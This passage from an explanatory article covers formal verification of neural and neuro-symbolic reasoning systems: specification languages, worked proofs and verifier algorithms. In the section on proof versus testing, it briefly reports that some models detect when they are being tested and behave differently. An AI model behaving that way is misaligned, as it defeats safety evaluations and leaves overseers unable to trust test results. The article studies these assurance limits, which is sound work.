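# Formal verification of learned reasoning systems against logical specifications

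## What does it mean to verify a learned reasoning system against a logic?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise, written requirement. It began with ordinary computer programs, whose steps are written by programmers. A learned reasoning system is harder to analyze because a trained neural network does some or all of the inference, and its conclusions depend on numbers that nobody chose individually. Verifying such a system against a logic means proving that its conclusions obey rules stated in that logic. People mean at least three different things by this, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

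### Networks and hybrid systems

A trained neural network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, and the same image always gets the same scores. Language models usually pick each word by random sampling, but the sampling happens after the network has computed its scores. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

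Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by eye. From two inputs x₁ and x₂ the network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always combine to x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout but uses untidy weights like those training tends to produce. The inputs (3, 2) now give 3.049, (4, 9) give 9.026 and (4, 93) give 92.79. The function is still fixed and looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum, but these three values don't show how inaccurate it can get.

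A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system joins a neural network to explicit rules. The network, called the concept extractor, turns raw input into values for concepts, which are human-named properties such as "red light". A reasoning layer then applies the rules to those values. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example with two rules. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must accelerate exactly when it is not braking. Many systems don't separate perception from rules this cleanly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from reasoning wholly implicit in a network, as when a language model works through a problem in text, to formal derivation.

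### Rules, entailment and counterexamples

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal logic, of what a system must or must not do. The choice of logic fixes what the statement can express:

- Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", which is enough for the braking rule: (red light ∨ car in front) → brake.
- First-order logic adds individual things and the words "every" and "some", as in "for every vehicle, if it is in front and closer than ten metres, brake".
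- Temporal logic adds order in time, as in "whenever the light turns red, the car brakes within a second and stays still until the light turns green".

An axiom is a statement that a reasoner takes as given. In the driving example, the axioms are the traffic rules plus the facts of the moment, such as "the light is red". Axioms entail a conclusion if it is true in every case where all the axioms are true. The two driving rules contain four statements (red light, car in front, brake, accelerate), which can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and five of these satisfy both rules. Adding the axiom "the light is red" leaves only two combinations, one with a car in front and one without. "Brake" is true in both, so the axioms entail it.

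Requiring an action to be consistent with a set of rules is weaker than requiring it to follow from them. On an empty road with a green light, the driving rules allow a car to brake or accelerate, so braking is consistent with the rules but cannot be derived from them.

Most specifications for networks have the same form, which Albarghouthi (2021) describes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For every input that meets the precondition, the network must produce an output that meets the postcondition. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, refutes the specification. Albarghouthi's smallest example is the function x + 1 with the specification "if x is at most 0.1, the output is at most 1". The input 0.1 is a counterexample because its output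 is 1.1.

Such specifications are nearly always partial. Nobody can write a formula that is true of all pictures of dogs and nothing else, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we probably would not need the network. So researchers specify parts of good behaviour, such as that a slightly brighter picture keeps its label. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specifying is harder than verifying. In *Logic and Neural Networks*, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues report that the verification group at a 2025 seminar complained that the field concentrates on a very narrow set of properties whose practical value may not match the effort spent on them.

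A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and looks for a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if it never answers "proved" when the property is false, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Neither is enough alone, because a verifier can be sound by never proving anything, or complete by answering "proved" to everything. Exact methods are both sound and complete, but Manginas and colleagues note that they do not scale to large networks, so many practical verifiers keep soundness and give up completeness. As *FAME* (2026) describes, these verifiers give a third answer, "don't know", for some properties that are true.

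The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because papers differ on what counts as a positive result. *FAME* defines soundness as "no false positives", while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says soundness prevents false negatives. They mean the same thing, because *FAME* counts a certified property as positive and the 2022 survey counts a violation as positive.

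### Three claims

Suppose a manufacturer announces that it has verified its car against the traffic rules. The announcement could mean any of these:

- **The output claim:** this one output follows from the rules.
- **The system claim:** every output on a stated set of inputs obeys the rules.
- **The meaning claim:** the symbols in the rules stand for what their names suggest.

The evidence for the output claim is a derivation, a chain of steps from the axioms to the conclusion. A separate, simpler program can check these steps regardless of how the system found them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid steps. Chiatti and colleagues count this as a strong assurance even though the network's choice of which lemma to try stays opaque. A checked derivation covers only one conclusion, so each new conclusion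 needs its own. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which applies Lean to algorithms for machine-learning systems, also points out that Lean checks a proof against the problem as stated, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

The system claim needs a proof that covers the whole stated set of inputs. That set is usually infinite, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Running the system cannot cover such a set, so a sound verifier has to reason about the function itself. The proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set. It must also apply to the deployed version of the system. A network may exist as training code, an exported file and a compiled program, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that someone can prove a property of one version while the deployed system executes another.

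Evidence for single outputs is easier to find than evidence for systems. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sorted 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking by what each formalises. They treated the step from evidence to verdict separately from the machine that performs it, and found the widest gap between existing tools and actual use for the machine.

The meaning claim is about the link between a symbol and the world, which researchers call grounding. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns from the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". Its trainers reward correct stopping but never tell it which images contain which object. The car's "red light" concept may then also activate for pedestrians. Since the rule requires a stop in either case, the car still stops whenever it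 should, and its accuracy does not reveal the fault. Researchers call this fault a reasoning shortcut.

A proof about the rule does not expose the fault either. The rule contains only the name "red light", and a verifier connects that name to whichever number the network outputs under that label. Similarly, a theorem that the car always stops for pedestrians is only about the output labelled "pedestrian". There is no practical way to join proofs about a network's numbers to proofs about what the numbers stand for, a problem that *Vehicle* (2024) named the embedding gap. To support the claim that a concept means what its name says, someone has to compare it with the world, usually by labelling images according to whether a red light is really there. Marconato and colleagues note that such labels are typically missing.

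### Proof and testing

Suppose testers run a system on 3,000 random inputs and see no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000. The test therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a violation rate below about 0.1%, but not a rate of zero. Statisticians call this 3/n bound the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen". A system with a true violation rate of 0.05% would pass the 3,000-input test about one time in five, yet it would break its rule about 500 times in a million decisions.

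Even the 0.1% figure holds only if the trials are independent and the inputs come from the same source as those the system will meet in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and adds a further condition: a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than an ability to pass tests. Some models can detect a test and behave differently. Kaur still defends testing where failures are common, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence. Testing is less useful when failures are rare. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts as from one that does harm once in 2,000, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

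Bollig's untidy network shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose the specification requires that, for any two inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.8 of the larger one. Nothing in the sample values suggests a violation, but the inputs (10, 0) are a counterexample because they give 10.853. The violations fill a thin triangle in that corner, about 0.019% of all permitted inputs, and a run of 3,000 uniformly random tests would miss the triangle entirely 57% of the time.

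If the tolerance is loosened to 0.9, the specification holds for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs, which no number of passed tests could have established. Over these inputs, the ReLUs switch on and off in only three combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, so its largest errors must lie at the corners of the region where that combination applies. There are five such corners in all, and the largest error among them is 0.853, at (10, 0).

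A proof needs a specification, a stated set of inputs and a mathematical model faithful to the real system, while a test drive needs only the car and someone who can recognise a mistake. The meaning claim relies on testing. Labelled images are a sample, so if a concept matches its label on 3,000 of them, the same 0.1% bound applies under the same conditions.

### Origins, and a scale of assurances

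Albarghouthi traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing proposed "unorganized machines" that could learn, a simple early form of neural network. In 1949 he proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. Tony Hoare's 1969 logic gave program proofs the precondition-and-postcondition form that neural network specifications still use.

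The other ingredient came from neural-symbolic learning, which, in the strict sense that De Smet and De Raedt (2025) adopt in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, aims to unite network learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning in a principled way. Researchers in that tradition wanted rules mainly as a source of knowledge, to make up for scarce training data or to improve predictions, and a rule can help with either even if nobody proves that the trained system obeys it. Belle and colleagues note that the common technique of adding a penalty for broken rules to the training objective does not guarantee that the rules hold, because training minimises a mixture of data error and rule violation.

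Chiatti and colleagues' RAIL (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) includes an assurance scale that orders these practices by how a requirement enters the system. At the weak end, developers train a network with no stated requirement and must rely on external validation. Further along, they use requirements as constraints during learning. These may be soft, like the penalty just described, or hard, like a "shield" layer that gives zero probability to forbidden outputs. Verifying the network or its outputs after training gives stronger assurance. Systems at the strong end are verified by design, meaning that the architecture itself guarantees the requirement.

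A system's place on this scale does not show which of the three claims it supports. AlphaProof ranks high, but Lean guarantees only that each finished proof is correct, which is an output claim, and not that the network will find a proof for the next problem. A shield layer that rules out acceleration whenever the "red light" concept fires supports a system claim about that concept, but it does not prevent acceleration when the concept misses a red light. Chiatti and colleagues describe their treatment as qualitative and call for formal definitions and concrete metrics to turn it into a practical tool.

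## How is a logical rule stated so that it applies to a neural network?

A verifier needs a formula over a network's inputs and outputs, and some rules translate into one almost word for word. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. Its five inputs include the distance between the two aircraft, so a rule about distant aircraft can express "distant" as an inequality on one input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such properties domain-specific because they depend on what the data mean. It distinguishes them from geometric properties, such as the requirement that nearby inputs get the same label, which don't depend on that meaning.

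### Stop signs and pixels

Nobody can directly state the rule "slow down at a stop sign" for a car that steers by camera, because its inputs are thousands of pixel values and nobody can write a formula that picks out stop signs from them. Splitting the concept into parts does not help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but points out that nobody can specify a leg in pixels either. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones do.

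Researchers can state a rule for the whole vehicle and leave the camera network without a specification. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, does this because its designers thought a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". To prove something about the network itself, though, researchers need something in the formula to replace the missing definition of a stop sign.

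### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, fill the gap with another neural network. They leave the driving network f as it is and train a second network, g, whose only job is to detect stop signs. The rule becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Both halves of the rule are now statements about the outputs of known functions. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. They imagine researchers sharing such networks in public repositories, and regulators or testing bodies issuing them as official references.

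Their language, NeSAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), keeps the precondition and postcondition of Hoare's logic and puts the networks between them. In NeSAL the stop-sign rule reads:

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The precondition requires both networks to receive the same image, the middle part stores their outputs, and the postcondition is the rule. A property can involve any number of networks, and the same network can appear twice. For example, a robustness property requires f to give the same label to a photograph and a slightly altered copy.

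To turn this into a single formula, Xie and colleagues give every neuron a variable and write a constraint that ties it to the layer before. In Bollig's small network, the first ReLU computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With Y for the value before the ReLU and X for the value after it, the constraint is:

Y = x₁ − x₂, and if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0, and if Y > 0 then X = Y.

Joining the constraints for all neurons of f with "and" gives a formula φ_f, which is true exactly when the variables hold the values that f computes. The same procedure gives φ_g. The rule then holds for every image if nothing satisfies

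precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ ¬postcondition.

A solution would be an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". A solver, a program that decides whether constraints have a solution, therefore either proves the rule or returns an image that violates it.

The formula treats the network that supplies the definition and the network being verified in the same way, so existing solvers need little change. Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, a widely used network verifier, by extending its input language and adding some bookkeeping. The standard query format was a bigger obstacle. VNN-LIB, which verifiers use in their annual competition, originally allowed only one network per query, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) lists properties of several networks among the things the format could not express. Users had to merge their networks into one file,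 so the file they verified was not one that they deployed. Version 2.0, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), accepts several networks in one query.

### What a proof is worth if the second network errs

Suppose a verifier proves for all images that f slows down whenever g detects a stop sign, and g detects 99 of every 100 stop signs in a fair road test. Any sign at which f fails to slow down must be one that g missed, so f fails at no more than about 1 sign in 100. The proof cannot show that f does better than that.

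The two kinds of error in g have different effects. If g outputs "yes" for a red balloon, the rule requires the car to slow down for it, and the verifier may report a violation by a sound driving network. A person can spot this mistake by looking at the balloon. If g misses a sign, the verifier produces no counterexample for it. If both networks overlook snow-covered signs, for example, the proof succeeds and nobody learns of the problem. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture.

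A specification network that never outputs "yes" would make the rule true of any driving network. This possibility matters when interpreting the experiments by Xie and colleagues, who trained small networks on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. One property they checked was that whenever a detector for some class outputs "yes", the main classifier chooses that class. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every check except one, which timed out after 30 minutes. For the traffic signs, it proved the property for all the networks.

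That second result covers every possible input, including pure noise, so it is surprising that separately trained networks agree completely. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution explains the agreement. Detectors that rarely detected anything would also explain it, so anyone relying on such a proof should check how often the specification network detects what it was trained to detect.

If g is good enough to define a stop sign, the manufacturer could install it in the car and brake whenever it outputs "yes", so a separate network might be unnecessary. Using g as a reference makes most sense for the official references that Xie and colleagues have in mind, where one carefully tested network could check the products of many manufacturers.

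Specification networks can also define which inputs a rule covers. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. It tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a rule can be limited to images with a small rebuilding error. Xie and colleagues tested the requirement that a digit classifier be confident in its answers. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise and none looked close to a real digit, but adding it made them look far more like the training data. The autoencoder is also a trained network and has errors too.

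Some researchers replace the detector with a system that produces images. *CAMUS* proposes a driving simulator. The settings for the number and position of pedestrians in a simulated scene determine which pixel patterns count as pedestrians, so a rule can refer to those settings. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The rule covers a region of those numbers that corresponds to right-hand bends, and requires the controller to steer right everywhere in that region. A proof of this kind covers only the scenes that the simulator or generative model can produce.

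### Reading concepts through a vision-language model

Training a detector for every concept in a rulebook takes a lot of labelled images. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead use CLIP, a model that has already learned many concepts from captioned images. CLIP turns each image or text into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. Its training pushes the vectors of an image and its caption to point in the same direction.

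Their language, Con_spec, is built on comparisons between concepts. The expression "wheels > ears" means that wheels are more strongly present in an image than ears, and a typical rule is:

predict(truck) → wheels > ears.

A rule can compare the evidence for two concepts. For example, if the model answers "truck", it should have found more evidence of wheels than of ears. Mangal and colleagues describe such rules as formal explanations, since they test whether the model gives its answer for the right reasons. A comparison also avoids having to decide how much evidence is enough for wheels to count as present.

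To give a concept such as "wheels" or "metallic" a numerical meaning, researchers feed CLIP several captions for it, such as "a photo of a metallic object" for "metallic", and average the resulting vectors. The average is the concept's direction. The concept's strength in an image, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and that direction.

This measures concepts in CLIP, but the model under test is a different one. It has two parts: an encoder, which turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into class scores. Mangal and colleagues connect the two models with an affine map,

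r(z) = Mz + d,

where z is the tested model's embedding of an image. They choose the matrix M and the vector d so that r(z) comes as close as possible, on average over the training images, to CLIP's own vector for the same image. After that, they can measure concept strength on r(z) without running CLIP's image encoder.

The map makes verification much cheaper. Both sides of a rule now depend only on the embedding, so the verifier can ignore the encoder, which is by far the larger part of the network, and analyse only the head. Comparing two cosines is also simpler than it looks. If a and b are the concept directions, scaled to length 1, then "a is stronger than b" means

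r(z)·a / |r(z)| > r(z)·b / |r(z)|.

Both sides have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves a linear inequality in z. The tested model's head was a single linear layer, which made the whole problem linear. The solver took at most a few seconds per rule.

### The RIVAL-10 experiment

Mangal and colleagues tried this on ResNet18, an image classifier, using RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People had labelled each photograph for eighteen attributes, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "wings". Mangal and colleagues treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, so 72 comparisons should hold for a truck. The ten classes together gave 522 comparisons.

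Mangal and colleagues first tested these comparisons on photographs kept out of training. For trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving the concept "text", and the other classes gave similar results. They had much less success with the proofs, even though they tried to prove only comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images.

The proofs used embeddings, each a list of 512 numbers, as inputs. Mangal and colleagues defined a box by the smallest and largest value of each number across all photographs that the model classified as trucks. The solver found violations inside this box, some slight and some large. "Rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" was far from holding. Building the box only from correctly classified photographs reduced the violations. Dividing the photographs into groups with similar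 neuron activity, and giving each group a smaller box, reduced them further, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Three boxes satisfied every rule, two for trucks and one for cars, but each contained only a single point.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They blame many of the violations on noise in the boxes. This is plausible because a box in 512 dimensions contains a vast number of points that no photograph would produce. The boxes can also exclude real photographs. A new photograph of a truck may have an embedding outside the box, where no proof applies.

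### What the map assumes

The method would be exact if r(z) equalled CLIP's own vector for every image, a condition that Mangal and colleagues call faithful alignment. Their map falls short of this, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images, and they show photographs where the difference matters. In one, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP correctly chose "plane" when given the photograph directly, but chose "ship" when given ResNet18's embedding through the map.

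In that case the concept reading repeated the tested model's mistake. When concepts are read from the model's own embedding, a rule compares the model's answer with the model's representation of the image, and both can be wrong together. A rule such as "if the answer is ship, ship-like features are stronger than plane-like ones" could hold for a photograph of a plane that the model labels a ship. Specification networks at least work from the pixels rather than from the model's embedding.

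Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning that CLIP and the map give each concept, and they check that meaning with statistical tests. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), replaces formal proof with statistical analysis. It uses concept comparisons to locate faults and to monitor a model while it runs.

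### The embedding gap

A rule can be hard to apply to a network even when every term in it has an exact definition. A rule about a car's position in metres needs no detector, but networks learn best from rescaled numbers without units, so a proof about those numbers does not by itself prove the rule in metres. *Vehicle* analyses this problem and introduces a specification language of the same name to address it.

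The analysis starts from an ordinary program s that relies on a network f for one of its steps. A function e, the embedding, converts meaningful quantities into the network's inputs, and a function u converts its outputs back. (This "embedding" is a conversion that programmers write down, unlike the learned embeddings in ResNet18.) The program therefore uses the combination u∘f∘e: convert, run the network, convert back. Three properties come into play:

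- The system property Ψ is what people care about, for example that the car stays on the road.
- The solution property Φ is what the program needs from the step that the network performs, in meaningful units.
- The network property Ξ is the corresponding condition on the network's raw numbers.

The proof then consists of three lemmas:

1. ∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)). Any function with the solution property makes the system safe.
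2. ∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network with the network property has the solution property once it is placed between the conversions.
3. Ξ(f). The trained network has the network property.

The first lemma concerns ordinary programs and physics, and suits an interactive theorem prover such as Lean or Agda, in which a person writes a proof and the machine checks it. The third lemma suits a specialised network verifier. Such verifiers have handled networks with millions of neurons, while interactive provers on their own have handled only a few hundred.

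Neither kind of tool suits the second lemma. Network verifiers work on continuous numbers and simple constraints, but e and u may contain arbitrary computation and convert discrete quantities. An interactive prover can express all of this, but its user would have to write out by hand, and reason about, a network property that may involve tens of thousands of inputs with no readable meaning. This missing link is called the embedding gap. Engineers commonly write the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the prover, and rely on their own judgement that the three versions agree.

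In Vehicle, developers write the solution property and the conversions once, in meaningful units. A compiler derives the network property and produces queries for Marabou, a statement for the prover, and a penalty for use in training. The method requires a formula for e. For a car that measures its position, e is a simple rescaling. For a camera, e would have to describe how a street becomes pixels, and *Vehicle* acknowledges that its method is currently hard to apply to vision or language.

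### The crosswind car

*Vehicle* demonstrates the method on a problem from Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide, so it is on the road when its position, measured from the centre line, is between −3 and 3. A crosswind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor has an error of at most 0.25. The task is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

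In each step, the model of the car updates four quantities:

- new wind speed = old wind speed + wind shift
- new position = old position + velocity + new wind speed
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + c(new reading, old reading)

Here c is the controller, which the network will implement. The solution property is a condition on c alone. For all readings x (current) and y (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25,

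|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The expression 2x − y, where x is the car's current position and y its previous one, gives the car's next position if it moves by the same amount again. The controller's output, added to this forecast, must be within 1.25 of zero.

A short calculation shows why that is enough. Let p be the previous position and q the current one. The car has just moved by q − p, which is its velocity plus the wind. In the next step it moves by the same amount again, plus the controller's correction and the new wind shift, so

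next position = 2q − p + c(x, y) + wind shift.

The controller has only the readings x and y, each of which may be off by 0.25. Replacing 2q − p with 2x − y therefore introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The condition keeps c(x, y) + 2x − y below 1.25 in size, and the wind shift adds at most 1. The next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, the first step moves it by at most 1, which is also safe. This is the first lemma, and *Vehicle* provides a full proof in Agda.

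The argument works for any controller that meets the condition, including the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x, which makes the expression exactly zero. So the car doesn't really need a network, and *Vehicle* calls the example a toy scenario.

### From metres to solver queries

The network does not receive x and y directly. The embedding e rescales each reading from the range [−4, 4] to the range [0, 1] by adding 4 and dividing by 8. With x₀ and x₁ for the network's two inputs,

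x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8, so x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4.

The limits change accordingly. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375, and a reading of 3.25 becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The output needs no conversion, so the network's output y₀ is the change in velocity. Substituting into the expression from the controller condition gives

y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4.

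A verifier searches for violations. The condition fails if this expression is −1.25 or lower, or if it is 1.25 or higher. In the low case, 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4 ≤ −1.25, and adding 4 to both sides gives the first query:

0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625
16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

This matches the query that the compiler generates in *Vehicle*. The second query has the same limits and covers the high case, with −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25. If Marabou finds no solution to either query for the trained network, the network has the required property. If it finds a solution, Vehicle converts that counterexample back into metres.

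If the car's previous sensor reading was 1 unit from the centre and its current reading is 2, the network receives x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.625, so 16x₀ − 8x₁ = 7. The first query then has a solution if y₀ is −4.25 or less, and the second if y₀ is −1.75 or more. The network must therefore change the velocity by something between −4.25 and −1.75. This range is hard to see from the queries, and an error in any of their constants would give a valid proof of the wrong statement. In the Vehicle source, the limits are 3.25 and 1.25, which someone who knows cars but not neural networks can check.

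Vehicle is limited to what Marabou can prove, so the rule must be linear and can mix "for every" and "there exists" only in ways that Marabou supports. If a specification breaks these limits, the compiler rejects it and reports which part caused the problem.

### Trust in the translation

The compiler now replaces the second lemma, so the safety of the car depends on the compiler's correctness. An Agda proof shows that Vehicle's translation into solver queries is sound, but the part that exports results to Agda was not formalised. Agda also doesn't check the network itself. It treats the network as an unknown function and relies on Vehicle's result that the network has the solution property. Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network and changes the file.

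Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, extended Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved the car safe in all four provers. The fingerprint check works in Agda and Rocq but not yet in Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. They also argue that the export step preserves the meaning of a specification, assuming the compiler's type-checker and related parts are correct. They accept that users must still trust the compiler, but consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is deliberately small.

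Daggitt and colleagues' most ambitious example is a medical device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network sets each dose from five measurements, including the current drug concentration and the patient's weight. The concentration changes continuously and depends on all earlier doses, so the safety proof needs derivatives and exponential functions. Agda's standard library does not even have a standard version of the real numbers, so they used Rocq, where the proof takes about 1,200 lines. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

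## How is a trained network proved to obey a rule, and how far can the proof be trusted?

The safety proofs for the crosswind car and the vancomycin device hold only if the trained network meets its condition on every permitted input, which has to be proved separately. As with the stop-sign rule, a verifier searches for an input that satisfies the network's constraints but breaks the rule, and the proof succeeds if none exists.

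The three-neuron network from Bollig, which outputs the larger of two numbers, is small enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output y stays below 1.2. The rule is true, because the larger of two such numbers is at most 1, but a verifier has only the weights to work with. It looks for a solution to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)
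y ≥ 1.2

Since x₂ is never negative here, ReLU(x₂) is always x₂ and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. Only the first of the three neurons can switch between its two modes. If its input is z = x₁ − x₂ and its output is f = ReLU(z), the network reduces to y = f + x₂.

### Exact solving

Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou answer such queries exactly. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, describe the procedure. On this example it could run as follows:

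1. The solver sets aside the condition f = ReLU(z) and keeps only simpler linear facts, such as f ≥ 0, f ≥ z and f ≤ 1.
2. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, finds a solution to what remains. It might choose x₁ = x₂ = 1 and f = 1, which gives y = 2.
3. The solver checks the condition it set aside. Here z is 0, so f should be 0 too, and the solution does not match anything the network does.
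4. The solver splits the query. In one case z ≤ 0 and f = 0. In the other, z ≥ 0 and f = z.
5. In the first case y = x₂, and in the second y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Neither can reach 1.2, so there is no counterexample.

If the solution in step 2 had passed the check in step 3, it would have been a genuine counterexample.

Each ReLU neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases to check. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of these in large batches, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

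Mixed-integer programming hands the same choice to a general-purpose optimiser. It adds a variable a for each switching neuron, which must be either 0 or 1. For the first neuron, whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ a, f ≤ z + 1 − a.

The constraints force f to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. Their constants come from the range of z, so the solver needs that range before it starts. A range that is much too wide makes the constraints looser and the search slower.

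### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on the permitted inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, z lies between −1 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 1. Adding x₂, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives an output between 0 and 2. The rule requires an output below 1.2, so the proof attempt fails.

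The rule may still be true despite this failure. An output of 2 would require both f = 1 and x₂ = 1, but f can only be 1 when x₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic loses this connection because it stores each range separately.

A method called CROWN keeps more of it by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line for f gives

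y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The bound has improved from 2 to 1.5, which is still not enough. If a may be any fraction between 0 and 1, the integer constraints above give the same line, since adding the last two yields 2f ≤ z + 1. Both methods lose precision by allowing the neuron to be partly on and partly off.

The lower bound can be chosen more freely, since any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the graph. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes for all neurons at once to make the final bound as tight as possible.

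### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and compute new bounds for each part. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. If z ≤ 0, then f = 0 and y = x₂, which is at most 1. If z ≥ 0, then f = z and y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is also at most 1, so this one split proves the rule.

The second case works only because the verifier keeps the formula x₁ − x₂. With plain intervals, f would still range from 0 to 1 and the bound would still be 2.

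On a larger network, branch and bound repeats these steps, discarding every part in which the bounds prove the rule and splitting the others again. For a ReLU network this eventually gives an exact answer, because the network is linear once every neuron's mode is fixed. The bounds often settle a part long before that. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that verifiers of this kind differ mainly in how they choose the splits and solve the parts, and that much of the work can run far faster on graphics processors.

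The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines all of these methods. Its developers describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a technique that feeds each split back into the bounds. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, with ranges that α-CROWN has already tightened. Another verifier, PyRAT, splits the input ranges for small networks and the neurons for larger ones.

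### What verifiers can solve in 2026

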